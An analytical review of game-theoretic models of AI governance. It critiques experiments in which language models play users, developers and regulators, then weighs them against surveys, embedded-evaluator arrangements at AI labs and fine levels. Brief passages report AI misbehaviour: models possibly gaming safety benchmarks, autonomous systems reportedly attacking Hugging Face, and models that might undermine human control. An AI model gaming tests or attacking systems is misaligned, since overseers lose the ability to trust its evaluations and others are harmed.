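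When commentators investigated regulators, developers were safe less often and regulators still mostly failed to enforce. Balabanova and colleagues call the regulators' behaviour a departure from the theory, but that depends on the cost of enforcement, c_R. They say that the parameters not shown in the figures match their earlier numerical examples, which use c_R = 0.5 and ε = 0.2 in the simulations with commentators as players. But the payoffs in the example prompt imply c_R = 5 and ε = −0.1, and at c_R = 5 the theory would predict lax regulators. The example could come from a separate run, but readers need the actual values to compare the results with the theory.

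The value of ε matters for users too. According to the discussion section, users always adopted AI because even unsafe AI gave them a positive payoff. That explanation works for ε = 0.2 but not for ε = −0.1.

### Missing run counts

Neither paper's main text gives the number of times each game was run. In the original FAIRGAME experiments, each game was run ten times. If the governance games also had ten runs per setting, a frequency of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 76%, and even an outcome that occurred in all ten runs could have a true frequency as low as 72%. More rounds per game would not fully solve the problem, because the ten rounds of one game share a history and so are not independent observations.

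The two models may also have run at different temperatures. Temperature controls how strongly a language model favours its most likely answer. The FAIRGAME experiments used the providers' default settings, 1.0 for GPT and 0.3 for Mistral Large. If the governance experiments did the same, Mistral Large's choices would look more decisive than GPT-4o's, because a lower temperature can exaggerate a preference but cannot reverse it. For example, an option with a 60% chance at a temperature of 1.0 would have a 79% chance at 0.3.

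In a later FAIRGAME study, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), including Han and Buscemi, ran 40 prisoner's dilemma games per setting with 2024 models. They multiplied every payoff by 0.1, 1 or 10, which doesn't change a payoff maximiser's best choice in any round. The agents' cooperation still changed with the size of the payoffs, and it also differed between English and Vietnamese prompts.

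### Training data, arithmetic or wording?

Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models' choices depended on both the payoffs and patterns in their training data. GPT-4o's varied choices, for example, might reflect the public's partial trust in AI, new rules such as the EU's AI Act, and the range of attitudes to safety among developers. Low trust might reflect the poor reputation of regulators. Buscemi and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses to test.

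Training data could explain almost any result after the fact. A general distrust of regulators does not obviously explain why conditional trust made users played by GPT-4o more trusting and those played by Mistral Large less so. Researchers could test the explanation by keeping the payoffs and replacing the story about AI with three unnamed players. If the refusals continued, the story could not be their cause. Neither paper reports such a test.

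In the FAIRGAME experiments, Buscemi and colleagues rewrote the prisoner's dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together. Cooperation stayed high, but the models identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma when asked, so the researchers could not tell whether the models tended to cooperate in general or were drawing on what they had learned about the game. The researchers argue that the governance game is too unusual for the models to have learned its solution, which would avoid this problem.

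Poor reasoning about payoffs is another possible cause. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied three open models that played repeatedly against opponents with fixed habits. The prompt also asked only for the letter of the chosen action. The researchers extracted an estimate of the opponent's strategy from each model's internal activity and calculated the best reply to that estimate. This reply would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games, so the models' internal activity contained useful information that they did not turn into good choices. One of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play.

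This finding makes arithmetic errors a plausible reason for GPT-4o's refusals at ε = 0.2, but it comes from different models and games. Researchers could test this explanation by letting the agents reason in writing before they choose, and by asking them what they expect the other players to do. They could then tell whether an agent refused because it was pessimistic about the other players or because it chose a poor response to what it expected.

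A more basic doubt is whether the models matched the options to the right actions. Balabanova and colleagues call the choices "Option A" and "Option B" so that words such as "trust" do not influence the models, but the prompt never states which option corresponds to which action. Its introduction describes the regulator as either trusting developers or requiring verification, the developer as fast or cautious, and the user as rejecting or adopting AI. In the payoff list, however, Option A means enforcing, being safe and adopting. A model that matched Option A to the action mentioned first would get all three roles backwards. As the user, it could choose Option A to reject AI, and its answer would be counted as adoption.

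Labels can confuse human readers as well. Huynh and colleagues say that Option A is defection, but the payoffs they list make Option A the cooperative choice. The label is correct only if the numbers are penalties, as they were in the original FAIRGAME experiments. If the prompts presented them as rewards, the reported cooperation rates would be reversed.

Later work confirms that presentation matters. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories pushed models towards self-interested choices. In a coordination game, where players had to pick the same option without communicating, shuffling the order of the options reduced success by 10.5 percentage points on average. The drop was only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so newer models seem less sensitive to order. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) kept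 the same labels and order throughout its main experiment and lists their influence as an unresolved question.

The governance experiments varied the payoffs, the model, the number of rounds and the personalities. They can show that these factors affected the results, although the missing run counts make that evidence less certain. They did not vary the story, the labels or the amount of reasoning allowed, so they cannot distinguish between the three explanations.

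### Can language models stand in for people?

Buscemi and colleagues hope that language models might capture aspects of real behaviour that payoff tables leave out. Neither governance experiment includes human players, so differences between the experimental results and the evolutionary predictions could reflect either more realistic behaviour or error.

Evidence from other economic games is mixed. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews studies in which language models reproduced the overall distribution of human choices, including in games about trust, fairness and cooperation. The models were sometimes more cooperative and altruistic than people, and their answers depended on the prompt. The review also notes that more capable models tend to be more deterministic. That is a disadvantage for simulating a population, because real users differ from one another,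 whereas repeated runs of a deterministic model give the same answer.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies of open models often don't compare their results directly with human data, and it includes such a comparison. Doing the same for the governance game would require people to play it with the same payoffs and instructions as the models.

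Cooperation varies widely between language models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, with random labels and option orders. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso compares this range with the average of about 37% among people in one-round prisoner's dilemmas, but the models played ten rounds, so the comparison is only rough.

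Part of the gap between the two extremes may come from differences in their opponents. The most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per pairing, while the cheaper ones also played one another. Comparisons among the cheaper models avoid this problem and still show large shifts between generations. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Results for GPT-4o in the governance game are therefore weak evidence of how its successors would play.

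Newer models also differ in games with several self-sustaining outcomes, the kind of game that conditional trust creates. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested groups of identical models in six games. In the weakest-link game, where a group does only as well as its least cooperative member, Claude Opus 4.6 agents earned an average of 5.00, compared with 2.44 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.62 for GPT-5.2. In a public goods game, all three models averaged between 5.1 and 5.6. How well one model's result applies to other models may thus depend on the game.

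Using a single model for every role is a further complication, because the players' choices may be correlated. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that agents cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a similarly correlated copy of themselves. The governance prompts did not reveal that all the players were the same model, so the effect of this correlation may have been small. But real users, companies and regulators do not share one source of habits and errors, so games that mix models would be a better test.

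### Can they stand in for institutions?

The case for treating a prompted model as a regulator or a company is weaker than the case for treating it as a person. Experiments with human players in economic games provide a benchmark, but no comparable body of experiments shows how regulators choose between strict and lax enforcement under controlled payoffs. A regulator's behaviour also depends on its budget, legal powers and staff, and it can change when a government appoints new leaders or the regulator copies a more successful agency. A single prompt represents none of these factors, whereas the evolutionary models represent at least the copying.

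Buscemi and colleagues also suggest that the experiments could help to predict how AI agents would respond to requests to help draft rules for AI, which organisations may ask them to do. For this purpose, the language model does not have to resemble a person, because its own behaviour is under study. But choosing between two options with known payoffs is very different from drafting a rule. A useful test would give realistic documents and tasks to the models that the organisation planned to deploy. The organisation would also have to repeat the test after each change of model, because cooperation has shifted so much between generations.

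## Evidence from real users, regulators and developers

### Adoption without trust

Many people use AI that they say they don't trust. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, aiming for a representative sample in each country. They found that 66% intentionally used AI regularly. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*.

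If both figures described the same kind of AI, at least 20% of respondents, or about 30% of regular users, would use AI regularly but be unwilling to trust it. The actual overlap is less certain because Gillespie and colleagues asked each respondent about their attitudes to one randomly assigned topic: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Someone who distrusts a hiring algorithm may trust the chatbot they use at home. KPMG, a professional services firm that sells advice on AI, helped fund the study, although the university team says it worked independently.

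In the United States, too, AI use has grown without a matching improvement in opinion. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults using AI daily for personal activities rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. Pew Research Center found that 52% of adults in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023 and up from 37% in 2021.

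Other polls also found that Americans are wary of AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of US adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, in a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 people with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes polling by Bentley University and Gallup in which only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026 and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one.

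Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that more adults expect AI to affect them negatively than positively, yet roughly one in four use chatbots every day. Using a chatbot can be in a person's interest even if they expect AI to harm them. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI, for example, cannot prevent that by refusing to use a chatbot. In the models, users compare what they get from adopting AI with what they get from abstaining, so a harm that happens either way has no effect on their choice.

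The equations therefore still hold if T means only "adopts", but high adoption is not a reliable sign of trust or of a healthy relationship between the public and regulators. A government that tracked only adoption would have seen a large improvement in 2025, although public concern did not change.

Continued use is also weak evidence of how harmful unsafe AI is. It implies that users expect the average value of the products available to them, y + ε(1 − y) in the notation used here, to be positive. If half of developers were safe, this would hold for any ε above −1, so people would still adopt AI even if an unsafe product did almost as much harm as a safe one does good.

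### How many users are discerning?

Conditional trust requires users who refuse AI when the regulator has a bad record. In the 47-country study, 70% said that AI needed regulating, and Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that only 43% considered current rules adequate. American voters are more doubtful. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters in a January 2026 poll lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

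If all of these doubters were discerning in the models' sense, they would not use AI. But NORC found that 62% of US adults used it at least occasionally in November 2025. If the two polls described the same people, at least 25% of adults would both use AI and lack faith in the regulator. That is about 40% of users, so at most 60% of users could be strictly discerning.

This upper limit barely tests the model, which needs only 12.5% of users to be discerning when enforcement is cheap and developers are safe. The polls are compatible with any share from zero to 60%. They are also about the federal government's general competence, whereas a discerning user judges the particular regulator that oversees a product, and most people have no such regulator to judge.

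Evidence on checking has a similar limit. The 47-country study found that 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and that 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI. The remaining 34% in the first figure is well above the share of users who needed to check in the repeated game with paid checks, about 11%, but users in that game stop buying when they find a problem. Someone who corrects a wrong answer and keeps using the same chatbot puts no pressure on the developer. Checking an answer is also much easier than checking whether a company has tested its model for rare and serious failures.

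Experiments with certification labels resemble the models more closely, because the researchers control what people know. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. A label showing that an AI system had passed an audit increased trust in the system and willingness to use it, and the effect was stronger where the stakes were higher. This supports the assumption that some users respond to an auditor's verdict, especially when unsafe AI could do them serious harm.

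The models depend most on how many users would look for an auditor's record and whether they would give up a product when that record turned bad, and the experiment did not measure either. Participants only said what they would be willing to do, and nobody lost access to a useful product by being careful. Their stated caution may greatly overstate real caution, since software shoppers almost never opened licence agreements even when doing so took one click. A label also shows users the information without their having to look for it.

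### What regulators and evaluators earn

A regulator in the conditional-trust model enforces because it would lose income (b_R) if users chose not to use AI. Public authorities rarely have this incentive. The California attorney general, who enforces the state's law on frontier AI, does not lose funding when people stop using chatbots.

The independent evaluators working inside AI companies fit it even less well. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has a team of six at Anthropic. The independence requirements in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. At OpenAI, the research organisation Transluce accepts no payment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

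For these evaluators, the part of b_R that rises with adoption is close to zero. Taken literally, the model predicts that they would do no careful work, because careful work requires b_R to exceed c_R. They do it anyway, presumably because they are committed to the mission and because funders and future staff value a reputation for rigour. These motives could have the same effect as b_R, but they would depend more on the opinions of donors and other researchers than on the choices of ordinary users.

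Developers can also reward or punish evaluators by controlling access. OpenAI approves the members of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant each request for more information. Transluce hopes to do a broader follow-up in early 2027, but this depends on an agreement that the two sides have not finalised. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may fear losing the next invitation. None of the three-population models includes this dependence, which works against the pressure from discerning users.

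Commercial ties can strengthen it. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

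The labour that enforcement requires is easier to measure. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months on four questions, a total of 24 person-months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. These pilots cover only part of a regulator's work, because evaluators can investigate and publish but cannot fine anyone. In the models, evaluators are closer to the commentators who investigate developers than to the regulators who enforce rules.

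Financial auditing gives an idea of what full supervision costs and how often private auditors fall short. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US-listed companies, had a budget of about $400 million for 2025. Its inspectors found that in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% the year before. The board picks many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these failures occurred despite the profession's long history and detailed standards, both of which AI auditing lacks.

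### What outsiders can learn

Real users cannot see an evaluator's record as clearly as users in the conditional-trust model can. They have to rely on published reports, and the companies can remove parts of those reports.

The agreements differ in what each company can withhold and in what the evaluator can say about it.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
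| What the company can withhold | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, and findings from staff conversations that OpenAI won't formally confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Non-public information, and every result about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can disclose | Whether it considers the redactions justified | How redactions affect its conclusions, and any refusal to confirm a finding | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

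Under these terms, Anthropic also gave up the right to veto METR's publications. It could have blocked or redacted an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal report, before METR had the new access. Anthropic requested no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

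Anthropic redacted more when it gave METR deeper access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which seems broader than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

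Access at OpenAI is more limited than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

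Evaluators' rights to describe redactions are valuable because they prevent a company from concealing that it withheld information, so readers know to treat a heavily redacted report with caution. But readers must still trust the evaluator, instead of the developer, to describe the missing evidence accurately.

METR's reviews also show how much a simple good-or-bad record would leave out. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. In November,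 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Someone who read only the bottom line would have seen the same message all three times. The details that distinguish a careful developer from a lucky one are in the reasoning, which few users will read. For conditional trust, this lack of variation matters more than an occasional wrong verdict, because users can't use a signal that never varies to reward anyone for doing better.

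Even an evaluator with complete access might be unable to tell safe developers from unsafe ones. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standard safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on a safety benchmark because it learned to game the test during training.

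In the models, reports do not have to be very accurate to make safety worthwhile. With the standard payoffs, and if every user followed the reports, safe products would need to receive good reports just over 12.5 percentage points more often than unsafe ones. That is a modest requirement for detecting faults in a shopping assistant. For rare and catastrophic failures, nobody yet knows whether evaluators meet it, because there are too few known failures to check their verdicts against.

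### Fines and the cost of safety

Safe development under an enforcing regulator requires the penalty u to exceed the safety cost c_P. Several laws now set penalties for the largest developers, but some have not yet taken effect.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

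Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act, as adopted in 2024, made the providers' duties apply from August 2025 and allowed the European Commission to impose these fines from August 2026.

In the standard payoffs, the cost of safety is 0.5 and the developer's benefit from a sale is 4, so safety costs 12.5% of the benefit. The comparison below uses revenue as a rough stand-in for that benefit and assumes one maximum fine a year.

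| Annual revenue | Safety cost at the model's ratio | State fine for one violation | EU fine at 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $62.5 million | $1 million | $15 million |
| $10 billion | $1.25 billion | $1 million | $300 million |

(At the lower revenue, the EU's €15 million minimum would apply if it came to more than 3%.)

On these figures, no single fine would deter a developer from skipping safety work. A $1 million fine offsets a saving of 0.2% of revenue for the smaller company and 0.01% for the larger one. The EU fine would deter a developer whose safety work costs less than 3% of turnover if detection is certain, or less than 1.5% if the authority catches half of violations. An authority could fine a company for several violations, but it would have to issue 63 state fines in a year to match the smaller company's assumed saving.

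The 12.5% ratio is the weak part of this comparison, because Alalawi and colleagues chose it for illustration and no company publishes what it would save by dropping all safety work. Much of the burden of safety work is probably delay rather than spending. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training in 2026 to improve safety after a series of incidents of model misbehavior. In a close race, a few weeks of delay could cost a company far more than any of these fines, or almost nothing if rivals slow down too.

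The state laws mainly require companies to publish their plans and report incidents, so they punish something narrower than unsafe development. Doing so usually costs much less than making an AI model safe, so the penalty may well exceed the cost of compliance while remaining far below the cost of safety. The game models assume that a developer who follows the rules always produces a safe product, but a real developer could report every incident on time and still release a dangerous system.

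Illinois comes closer to the role of the enforcing regulator. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits could eventually give discerning users the series of comparable reports they need on each developer and auditor. No US state yet has a record of mandatory frontier audits from which to judge auditors' diligence.

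The models hold the penalty u fixed, so developers can only respond to it, but real developers can also try to change penalties by helping to write the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill by Anthropic that would have overridden much state law. He considers the draft stronger than an existing federal proposal in some respects and weaker in others, and doubts that passing it would clearly be better than passing nothing.

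### Do developers copy one another?

The spread of embedded evaluators is a small test of the assumption that developers imitate their peers. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators deep access, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI, which Mowshowitz describes as a response to Anthropic's pledge. Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors a month later.

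In the models, a developer copies a peer because the peer earns more. OpenAI copied Anthropic's policy just after it was announced, too early to know whether it was profitable. NPR reports that OpenAI's own autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Altman made his promise after details of the attack alarmed the field. Both companies also signed up to a White House accord on working with independent evaluators. Public pressure and government persuasion may explain the timing better than imitation of a successful peer.

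OpenAI also copied the policy incompletely, offering narrower access than Anthropic did. In the models, strategies are fixed options that an imitator adopts in full. Real companies can adopt a weaker version under the same name and share in the good reputation while giving up less. With so few frontier developers, one company's choice can change the industry's average behaviour more than the smooth curves of the replicator equation imply.

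### Which quantities can be estimated

The evidence supports estimates for some of the models' quantities and only loose limits for others.

| Quantity | Can researchers estimate it now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who adopt | Yes, from repeated surveys | Usage broken down by product |
| Share of discerning users | Only an upper limit | Behaviour after a regulator's record changes |
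| Harm from unsafe AI (ε) | No | A reliable way to tell which products are unsafe |
| Regulator's income from adoption (b_R) | Roughly; near zero for public bodies and unpaid evaluators | The value of reputation and continued access |
| Enforcement cost (c_R) | Partly, from staff time | The cost of an audit thorough enough to detect unsafe development |
| Penalty (u) | Only the legal maximum | The chance of detection and the size of actual fines |
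| Safety cost (c_P) | No | Companies' spending and the value of lost time |

Whether safe development is stable depends on how u compares with c_P and how b_R compares with c_R, and each comparison includes at least one quantity that nobody has measured well. Researchers could get better data for the first comparison without learning any company's secrets, for instance by asking developers in confidence how long specific safety tests delayed a release. Better data for the second would require evaluators to disclose who funds them and what they would lose by being lenient.

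### Human players

Nobody appears to have tested the full game of users, developers and regulators on human subjects, but economists have run experiments on the inspection game, a smaller, related game. In *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014), participants played employers, who could pay to inspect, and employees, who could work or shirk. Standard theory predicted that fines for shirking would encourage work more effectively than bonuses for working. Fines did deter shirking, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted.

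The result for fines gives some support for using penalties, while the result for bonuses shows that people do not always respond to payoffs as strongly as a model predicts. Ordinary participants are the right subjects for studying users, but the results may not transfer to companies, which have lawyers and accountants to work out the payoffs.

An experiment on conditional trust could be small. Each participant could play a user who decides whether to adopt a product, both when the regulator has a good record and when it has a bad one, with real money at stake. Those who adopted only when the record was good would count as discerning, though some would do so by chance, so each participant would need several rounds. If the true share of discerning users were 12.5%, about 470 participants would be enough to estimate it to within three percentage points. The researchers should also let participants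 adopt without seeing the record, because unconditional trust undermines discernment in the equations. Charging a small fee to view the record would then show how quickly the discerning share falls as information becomes more expensive.
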